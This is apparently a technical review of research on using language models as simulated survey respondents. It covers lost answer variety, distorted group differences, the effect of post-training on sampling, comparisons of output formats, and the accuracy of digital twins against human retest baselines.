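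*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. The study compared 21 silicon samples, generated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, with three human samples on 123 variables. The silicon samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results, but not as good at matching human answers. Getting the same percentages from a repeated simulation is therefore little evidence that they are accurate.

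### Disagreement among similar people

In Chen and colleagues' study, the models' single answers also varied little. The researchers ran each prompt twice at temperature 1, a setting meant to allow variety. On the GSS, Sonnet's answer changed between runs 1.1% of the time and Haiku's 2.6%. If the people who fit a description split 60/40 on a question, two random draws from them should differ 48% of the time. So these models behaved almost as if they were returning the most likely answer for each persona.

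The prompt's instruction to "predict how this specific person would answer" may have encouraged this, because the best response to it is a point prediction. A researcher who pools such answers is treating predictions about individuals as a sample from the population. The same models, given the same profiles, came much closer to the human distribution when they could state probabilities.

Lost variety is easier to see in counts than in yes/no answers, because a few heavy buyers can account for much of the spread. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010 in which 52 young Koreans imagined shopping for instant noodles. Each saw twelve promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift on one of three brands, and reported for each promotion whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models then answered the same questions with the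 respondents' profiles in the prompt. The data had never been public, so the models could hardly have memorised them.

For the number of packs, no model beat a simple baseline that used the pooled distribution of all human answers for every promotion. This baseline's average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions was 0.641 packs, compared with 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.968 for GPT-5.2. Moon and colleagues also scored a baseline that gave the correct human average for each promotion but no variation, and its distance was 2.665. Eight of the ten models fell between the two baselines.

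Moon and colleagues conclude that the models lost the spread and tails of human purchases, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the gap between their averages, and for most of the models it was barely larger. GPT-5.2 missed the average by 1.901 packs, nearly its whole distance of 1.968. Shifting every human answer by 1.901 packs would give almost the same score with no loss of variety, so the score doesn't show how much variety GPT-5.2 lost. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence for their conclusion, because it had the most accurate averages, with an error of 0.726, but a distance of 1.810. A researcher who checked only averages would have picked it as the best of the ten, although three other models matched the human distribution more closely.

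The models reproduced brand choice far better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a divergence of 0.014 from the human shares, compared with 0.074 for the pooled human distribution. But each prompt listed the respondent's own brand preferences, for example 50%, 30% and 20%, so the models were given most of the answer. Four of the models answered yes under every promotion when asked whether people would buy at all.

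The pooled distribution is a hard baseline to beat here, because promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly and because it is built from the same answers that the models had to predict. It ignores promotions, so it would be less accurate in a market where they matter more. The sample of 52 shoppers in their twenties is also a small basis for conclusions about consumers in general.

### Differences between groups

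Pew's finding that twins exaggerate group differences agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait explains, both for people and for the simulation. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the variation in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain 1.5% of the real variation and as much as 67% of the simulated variation. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories, but a marketing team that relied on the simulation would think the subject was sharply polarised.

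Chen and colleagues then examined what would happen if a team used simulated answers to target the group with the strongest views. With single answers from Sonnet, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. The team would have targeted the wrong group in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS comparisons. In 28% of the WVS comparisons, Sonnet's answers showed a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was at most 10; for Haiku and Llama 70B the rate reached 41%. In the most striking case, views on the government's responsibility to provide for people differed between education levels by less than 5 points among real respondents and by 74 points in the simulation.

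The typical figures should be discounted somewhat, because the simulated side of each comparison uses only about 100 personas per question, while the human side uses thousands of people. With 100 personas spread over seven political categories, chance alone will make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation. On the GSS, the median excess over the human figure was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so noise could account for much of it. Small groups also widen the gap between the highest and the lowest. In addition, picking the wrong group matters little to a marketer when the groups hardly differ. None of this comes close to explaining the 67% figure or the 74-point gap.

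*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys of the US and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime and politics. It grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than assuming no group differences and assigning every group the survey's average answer. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

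It doesn't take a very bad simulation to lose to the average. Suppose that a group's true position is $d$ points from the overall average and that the simulation puts it $m$ points away. If the simulation has the overall average right, it beats the flat guess only when

$$|m - d| < |d|$$

For a group above the average, this means that $m$ must lie between 0 and $2d$. The model does worse than the flat guess if its difference is in the wrong direction or is more than twice the real one. Exaggeration on the scale that Chen and colleagues found would often exceed that limit. The flat guess has an unfair advantage, though, because it uses the real survey's average. A model that got every group difference right but the overall level wrong could still do worse.

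Wang and colleagues found that models understated differences between groups rather than exaggerating them. They looked at 2,549 differences that were clearly present among people and at least 5 points wide. Even with the person's full profile in the prompt, the median model's differences were about a fifth of the human size. It reproduced only 42% of the differences in the Pew data, and about one in nine of the differences that the models did show were in the wrong direction. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for retirement income, but seven models reversed the order.

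The regression reproduced 82% of the differences in the Pew data. Among the language models Wang and colleagues ran on the survey, which included the newer commercial models GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, the best reproduced about 60%. Larger open-weight models did better than smaller ones from the same family, by 6 to 18 points. In Chen and colleagues' study, more capable models showed no such improvement, and Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku.

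### How models can flatten and exaggerate at once

Much of the contradiction comes from measuring different things. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and belong to two groups of equal size, with ratings that follow a bell curve in each. A simulation moves the two averages closer together but removes nearly all the disagreement within each group:

| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 45 and 55 | 48 and 52 |
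| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 2 |
| Gap between the averages | 10 | 4 |
| Variation that group membership explains | 6% | 50% |
| Gap in the share who rate it above 50 | 20 points | 68 points |

This simulation understates the difference between the groups when measured by the gap between averages, but exaggerates it by either of the measures below that one, because so few people in one group now overlap with people in the other. Chen and colleagues used the share of variation explained and the share of people at the high end of the scale, which are both sensitive to lost variety in this way, unlike the group-averaged probabilities that Wang and colleagues used. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an August audit of simulated respondents, also reports a restricted range of answers together with demographic effects that have no support in human data.

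The choice of comparisons also affects the results. Wang and colleagues included only real, sizeable differences among people, whereas Chen and colleagues included questions on which people hardly differ. If a model's group differences bear little relation to the true ones, they will look too small where people differ a lot and too large where people differ little. Ratto found that models rarely reproduce which groups differ most, as one would expect from such a model.

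The topic also matters, though the studies don't yet give a simple rule. In the Pew data, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, so attitudes were harder to predict, but much of the difference in them was predictable. The contrast was clearest for religion, where the model kept 63% of the typical difference in circumstances and none of it in attitudes. Ratto, however, found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience while enlarging some differences by education, sex and race. Perhaps models reproduce differences in circumstances well only when the circumstances follow directly from the group label, as owning shares follows from a high income.

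### Rounding or wrong beliefs?

If a model has learned each group's distribution of answers but gives the most likely answer for every persona, asking it for probabilities instead fixes the problem. This doesn't work if the model has learned the wrong distributions, because the probabilities will also be wrong.

Rounding clearly causes part of the exaggeration. The Claude models gave nearly the same single answer every time, though their stated probabilities on the GSS were not far off. The three larger models in Chen and colleagues' study had Brier scores, summed over all options, of 0.52 or 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a table of each demographic group's real answers. On a two-option question, missing the true probability by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the score. Errors of that size matter, but unlike rounding, they can't make a mildly divided public look completely polarised.

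Wrong beliefs must explain the reversals, because rounding can't put two groups in the wrong order on a yes/no question, and Wang and colleagues didn't round. Their models assigned higher probabilities to the wrong group. On the World Values Survey, the three larger models' stated probabilities were also worse than the table's, with Brier scores of 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.71 to 0.74, so wrong beliefs about people in other countries probably contribute more to the errors there.

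Wang and colleagues also tested whether the simulated differences between groups came from the demographic profile in the prompt or from the person's earlier answers. They kept each person's eight earlier answers but swapped in a random other person's profile. The median model reproduced 36% of the human differences in the Pew data when they grouped the results by the profile in the prompt, and 12% when they grouped them by the respondents' real demographics. For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The simulated gap was 51 points by the income in the prompt and 2 points by real income. The model's estimate of the gap was roughly correct, but it relied on the income label and made little use of the person's earlier answers.

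Chen and colleagues' comparison of answer formats gives a rough idea of how much rounding contributes. For Llama 70B on the WVS, the median excess in the variation that demographics explain fell from 13.6 percentage points with single answers to 5.4 with stated probabilities, which would mean rounding caused more than half of it. For Sonnet, the excess barely changed on the WVS, from 10.7 to 10.3, and rose on the GSS, from 8.1 to 10.4. It is unclear from the paper whether the calculation used the whole stated distribution or only its likeliest option. If it used only the likeliest option, the results for stated probabilities would still include rounding. Anyone with a model's stated probabilities can check the effect of rounding on their own questions by calculating each group gap twice, once from the probabilities and once from the likeliest answers, and comparing both with existing human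 survey results.

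## Why do models that can describe a distribution fail to sample from it?

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B so that A would come up 70% of the time. Over 200 requests at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they asked it to state the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

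Stating the distribution was easy here because the prompt contained it. Survey questions are a harder test because the model has to know how people answer. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 Pew survey questions with five-point answer scales. When they pooled its answers for 100 personas per question, the average total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46. When they asked once per question for the distribution, without personas, the average was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

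Only one of the methods uses personas, so this comparison changes two things at once. The mix of personas doesn't explain the gap, since personas copied from the people who had answered each question did no better (0.48). Chen and colleagues also found a large gap when they kept the profiles fixed and changed only the output format.

### From scores to one repeated answer

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random with those probabilities. Only the last step is random, so A comes up in 70% of calls only if the model's scores give it a probability of 0.7. With scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and temperature $T$, the odds are

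$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(s_A - s_B)/T}$$

At temperature 1, a 70/30 split requires a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ between the scores. GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, so B comes up about once in 2.5 million calls at temperature 1, and once in 1,600 at temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface accepts. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

A developer with full control of a model could set the temperature to 17, but this would also bring the probability of every irrelevant token closer to that of the answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures up to 10 in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The models still failed to produce the requested distributions, and many replies became unreadable. The temperature needed also varies with the requested distribution. From the gaps that Jang and colleagues report, a 50/30/20 split would need a temperature of about 7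 and an uneven five-way split at least 56, while no temperature gives equal shares to two answers with different scores.

Rescaling works better when a researcher can read the model's internal probabilities and discard the irrelevant tokens. On the 2024 benchmark of Meister and colleagues, a fitted temperature cut GPT-4's average distance from human answers from 0.550 to 0.273, but cut Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Evidently, GPT-4's scores still contained much more information than Llama's about how common the less likely answers were.

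Telling GPT-4o the desired frequencies made its answers more concentrated. Without the instruction, the gap between A and B was 6.5. When Jang and colleagues changed the target from 70/30 to 30/70, all 200 answers switched to B. GPT-4o responded to the numbers as if they identified the correct answer.

This suggests why describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it. "70% and 30%" is a correct description, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct reply will give it reliably. When sampling, no single reply is correct and the model has to leave some probability on the less common answer, so concentrating on one reply distorts the sample.

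Reasoning steps don't necessarily help, because they also need a source of randomness. In one version of the prompt, GPT-4o had to write a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it to an answer, with everything below 0.7 meaning A. Over 200 runs, its numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it applied the rule correctly and answered A every time. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it replied 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it replied 37 in 52%.

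Models that fail to match a distribution when asked for one answer at a time can match it when asked for a list. The frequencies in lists of 20 came within 0.05 of every target, whereas lists of one did as badly as ordinary calls. But the entries in a list aren't independent draws. The order was nearly the same in every list, and for a fair coin GPT-4o mostly alternated heads and tails, writing out the proportions instead of sampling. An analyst can use the frequencies in such a list but shouldn't treat the entries as 20 respondents when calculating a margin of error.

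### What post-training changes

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five targets, ranging from a fair coin to an uneven five-way split. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the target's most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets, so the post-trained Qwen had no useful variety left. The three base models also sampled imperfectly, each missing both uneven five-way targets by 0.30 or more.

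The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the error at each stage. It was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. It rose to 0.411 after training on preferences between pairs of replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't show how much each kind of training would raise the error by itself.

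The base models also had an advantage, because their prompts included three worked examples and the post-trained models' prompts didn't. A second experiment removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout. The researchers applied the change that post-training had made to Qwen2.5's weights in steps of a quarter. The error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and reached 0.519 with 1.25 times the change. Not all further training raises the error. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model and learned from a huge amount of additional text and code, had a slightly lower error than the base (0.168 against 0.203).

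Newer models show the same contrast. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit and read their internal probabilities. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit, while its base version put no more than 14% on any digit.

Preference training has a known tendency to concentrate answers. In the standard setup, the trained model's ideal probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

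where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose that model splits 70/30 and raters like the commoner answer slightly better, giving it an extra 0.5 in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds are multiplied by $e^5 \approx 148$, and 70% becomes 99.7%. Raters do seem to have such a preference. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that annotators favour replies that base models already find likely, even among equally correct ones.

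This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also lost variety, and its developers describe supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning may be responsible. If a training set pairs most questions with one good answer, a model that imitates it well will learn to give one answer.

Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning itself has no built-in direction. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. For a 70/30 split it is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If $p$ is the human distribution and $b$ the model's error for each answer, the model's collision probability differs from the human one by

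$$\sum_k b_k^2 + 2\sum_k p_k b_k$$

The first term always reduces variety, but the second can reduce or increase it. A model that answers 90/10 collides more often than people by $0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24$. For a model that answers 50/50, the difference is $0.08 - 0.16 = -0.08$, so it collides less often than people. Both models are off by 20 points, but the error towards the majority changes the collision rate three times as much. Random differences between training runs add another term that also reduces variety on average.

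Their experiments found that models can vary their answers too little or too much. On three large surveys, three of four small Gemma and Qwen models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did. Fine-tuning on enough human survey answers brought the typical ratio of model to human repetition close to 1, although small training sets made Qwen3.5-2B worse. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the answers are right, because a model that splits 30/70 on a question where people split 70/30 repeats answers exactly as often as they do.

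### Is a repeated answer a mistake?

The prompt clearly asked for a 70/30 split, so answering A 200 times failed to follow it. An ordinary silicon-sample prompt only describes a person and asks for that person's answer. It doesn't state that the call is one of many or that the answers should vary, so the most likely answer is a reasonable reply, as it was to Chen and colleagues' prompt.

Jang and colleagues measured the repetition by asking GPT-4o 20 of the Pew questions 50 times under each of five personas. In 57 of the 100 question-persona pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the replies. Although a real person would also mostly repeat themselves if asked the same question twice, each persona contained only six demographic facts, which fit many Americans who disagree with one another. A constant answer is therefore reasonable as a point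 prediction but not as a random draw from that group.

If the answers are point predictions, they should be close to the typical answer for each profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this on 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each respondent's profile, including personal values, and asked 15 attitude questions. They also estimated the average human answer for each profile, which explained 19.2% of the variance in real answers. This figure determines how a perfect prediction and a perfect draw would score:

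| Source of the answer | Correlation with the profile's average answer | Correlation with the real person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Profile's average answer | 1 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Random person with the same profile | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The models' answers were more typical of the profile than a random person's would be, but far less typical than the best prediction. Answers from repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12% as much as answers from different people with the same profile. So the models were nearly as consistent as a forecaster who always gives a best guess, but much less accurate. A researcher who wants point predictions can justify the repeated answers, but the errors are still a problem.

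### Which output format works best?

Meister and colleagues' benchmark compares three ways to get a distribution from the same model: reading its internal probabilities, asking it for a sequence of 30 answers, and asking it for percentages. Each method's score is the distance between its distribution and the human one, so lower is better.

| Model | Internal probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
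|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model, and the internal probabilities were worse than spreading answers evenly over the options (0.363). But even the stated percentages weren't very accurate. On the two datasets where people tried the same task, GPT-4's error was 0.204, only somewhat lower than the human guessers' average of 0.250.

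Ahnert and colleagues found a smaller advantage when models stated a distribution for each persona. In their regressions, this reduced subgroup error relative to forcing a single valid answer by 0.048 for the 2016 US election, 0.108 for the 2017 German election and 0.012 for the 2025 German election. On US attitude questions, stated distributions did slightly worse. The advantage may be small because vote choice depends heavily on traits such as party, so using the best guess for each persona loses less variety. Internal probabilities did about as well as forced answers on the US surveys but much worse on the German elections, where voters had nine or ten options.

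The details of the answer scale can matter as much as the format. Wang (2026) reports in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that, on the European Social Survey, the response format determined whether a model ranked countries in the right order or in reverse. The loss of variety can be more extreme on questions that let people tick several options. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes options that no simulated respondent ticks.

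### The cost of verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several possible answers together with their probabilities. For a question with fixed options, it is nearly the same as asking for the distribution. Jang and colleagues tried both on the Pew questions and found no significant difference (0.23 and 0.22).

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested verbalized sampling on the Turkish part of the World Values Survey. With ordinary persona prompts, the dispersion ratio (simulated standard deviation divided by human standard deviation) was between 0.40 and 0.56 for GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 left the ratio at about 0.5. Verbalized sampling raised it to between 1.26 and 1.37, so the simulated variance went from roughly a quarter of the human variance to about 1.7 times the human variance. Total variation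 distance still fell by 0.07 to 0.10, so a researcher who looked only at that improvement would miss that the simulated answers had become too spread out.

Özkan reduced the excess spread in two ways. Sharpening the distribution brought the spread closer to the human level but shifted the average answer, which made the overall match worse. A correction that kept the average fixed brought the ratio down to 1.11 and improved the match by 0.02. A researcher needs human answers to similar questions to know how large a correction to make. The three models came from different developers, but the test covered only one country, and the direction of the error could differ elsewhere.

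A model can also state a distribution accurately from memory. Özkan's models matched the official result of a past Turkish election to within 0.05, while individual personas gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of 42.6%. The result was well known before the models' training ended, and Özkan attributes the match to recall. GPT-4o may also have recalled the published Pew results that Jang and colleagues used, but a model cannot recall results for a new question.

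Stated distributions for separate questions also don't show which answers the same person tends to give together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how far each real respondent's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated set. Correcting the simulated totals for each question reduced this distance, but the simulations still did worse than a simple statistical model that was fitted to human data and preserves the correlations between answers.

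### Adding variety to individual answers

Some simulations need an answer from each persona, for instance when simulated people react to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues propose randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from call to call, which gives 36 combinations. On the Pew questions, this reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 for a stated distribution. Changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

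There is some evidence that the improvement came from more than added randomness, although almost any extra variety would bring a collapsed distribution closer to the human one. On 25 questions, the correlation between simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Pooled answers from Qwen3-8B also moved towards the distribution that the same model described, and ended up closer to it than to an even split.

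But people with the same demographics disagree because each has fairly stable views, not because they saw the options in a different order. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse, and longer backstories. These reduced the artificial correlation between opinions on unrelated issues, but mainly by adding noise. On Qwen, the agreement between a persona's answers ten days apart fell to 33% to 59% of the human level, and forcing consistent answers undid the gains. Giving each persona lasting traits, such as an interest in politics and a few departures from the party line, worked better, though the errors remained larger than the differences between human samples. Like the methods that added noise, varying the prompt may make a persona's answers inconsistent if it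 answers many questions.

### Do reasoning models sample better?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it could in principle construct a random draw. Gu and colleagues asked recent Gemini models 1,024 times to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about 0.1% of the time, although strong models could explain that a uniform choice was best. Models often settle on an answer while reasoning, so temperature then adds little variation to the final token.

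Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Plain sampling missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists of 20 were never off by more than 0.05. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time.

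Reasoning can help when the prompt provides a method. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string first and compute their answer from it, for example by adding the character codes and taking a remainder. For uneven choices between two options, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target by 85% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and by 98% for DeepSeek-R1. A string works better than a single random number because the characters' biases partly cancel. If the characters are independent and each has total variation distance $d$ from uniform, the bias of the sum shrinks at least as fast as $(2d)^n$ for a string of $n$ characters. With $d = 0.3$ and 20 characters, that factor is about 0.00004.

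Supplying the random number in the prompt also works. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use such a number to choose fairly among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion could use it to sample from a bell curve. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports partial success without supplied numbers. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think followed a bell curve more closely when it reasoned first, in a procedure that builds each sample from the previous one.

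These methods help a model draw from a distribution it has already worked out, but survey simulations also need that distribution to be right. Ahnert and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3 brought no consistent improvement. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* found that no reasoning effort, temperature or model tier brought simulated respondents up to its statistical baseline. The newest models tested directly on sampling were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best models of December 2026 are stronger and may sample better.

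## How well do models predict what a particular person will answer?

A model that can't sample from a distribution may still predict individual answers well, because a best guess about one person needs no randomness. Researchers test this by leaving a person's real answer out of the prompt and counting how often the model guesses it. The count means little by itself, because if 90% of people answer a question the same way, a model with no information about the person can be right 90% of the time by always guessing that answer.

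### What to compare an accuracy figure with

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, the public data set behind Peng and colleagues' digital twins. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in three sessions. In a fourth session, two to four weeks later, they answered 88 of the questions again. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and asked it to predict those 88. The twins' predictions scored 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses on a scale. People's second answers scored 81.7% against their first, so the twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers.

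That ratio overstates the twins' performance, because random guesses scored 59.2% on the same questions, which is 72% of the retest figure. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and the retest is 100%, the twins scored 56%.

Giving everyone the most common answer is usually a harder baseline to beat than guessing at random. Comparing the language model with a statistical model that has the same facts about each person shows whether the errors come from the language model or from a lack of information. Researchers have to test the statistical model on people whose answers weren't used to fit it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a regression on the six demographic facts in its prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the regression's agreement with people's answers about vaccine safety was 0.39 for the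 people used to fit it and 0.31 to 0.37 for others.

A good forecaster can exceed the retest figure, although it is often treated as a ceiling. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 90% of the time. Two of her answers agree 82% of the time, like the draws for renters, while a forecaster who always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. But memory can raise the retest figure, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

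### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, published the largest test of digital twins in *Science Advances* in September 2026. Between April and June 2025, they invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article, and some used previously unpublished material.

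GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions as that person. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
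| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference well within chance. The participants' own retest score of 0.817 is a rough guide to what is attainable, but it comes from different tasks, used by Toubia and colleagues. Bland predictions can also score well on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, always predicting the midpoint scores 0.75.

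Correlation measures whether the people whose twins give high answers also give high answers themselves. The average correlation of 0.197 is low but not due to chance, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, a correlation of that size would mean that the twins' answers put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Even the model with no personal information had a correlation above zero. Peng and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that this happened because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers reflected those differences.

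For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. The second pair would help a company decide which customers to contact first, but would not give it more accurate ratings.

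The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, but a narrow spread helps individual predictions when the correlation is low. With $r$ for the correlation, $s$ for the dispersion ratio in standard deviations, and $b$ for the gap between the two averages in human standard deviations $\sigma$, the squared error is

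$$\frac{E\big[(\hat Y - Y)^2\big]}{\sigma^2} = b^2 + 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

Suppose $r = 0.2$ and the averages match. Giving everyone the average ($s = 0$) has an error of 1, while twins with the full human spread ($s = 1$) have an error of 1.6. The error is lowest at $s = 0.2$, where it is still 0.96. Above $s = 0.4$, the twins predict worse than giving everyone the average. Stretching these twins' answers to the human spread, without making the answers more informative, would therefore make the individual predictions worse.

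The twins' average answers also differed from people's, by 0.352 standard deviations on average, which is about as close as a survey of eight to ten randomly chosen people would come. Some of the error arose because the twins' answers reflected more knowledge or reasoning than people's did. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, compared with about 10% of people. In another question, about 45% of people but only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk.

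In the mega-study, accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Correlations were lower on political questions and questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and higher on questions about personality or cooperation.

Other settings made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and Centaur, a Llama model trained on psychology experiments. The original GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 had the best overall result, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

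The records may simply contain little that bears on the new questions. To check, Peng and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, on other participants' answers to each new question, for the 106 outcomes with the most respondents. Even when trained on 650 people, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that a better model with the same records would have limited room to improve. The twins matched the correlation of trees trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of trees trained on about 75. This is the study's most favourable result for the twins, because they had seen no answers to the new questions.

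### Two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results by using interviews. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours on their lives and views. A model then read the transcript and answered the General Social Survey as that person.

The original 2024 version reported an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this figure is normalised by dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' agreement with their own answers two weeks later. People often quote it as if the model got 85% of the answers right. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the raw percentages. The last column below rescales them so that the most common answer scores 0% and the retest scores 100%.

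| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Divided by the retest | Distance from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Boosted trees, demographics and survey answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
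| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

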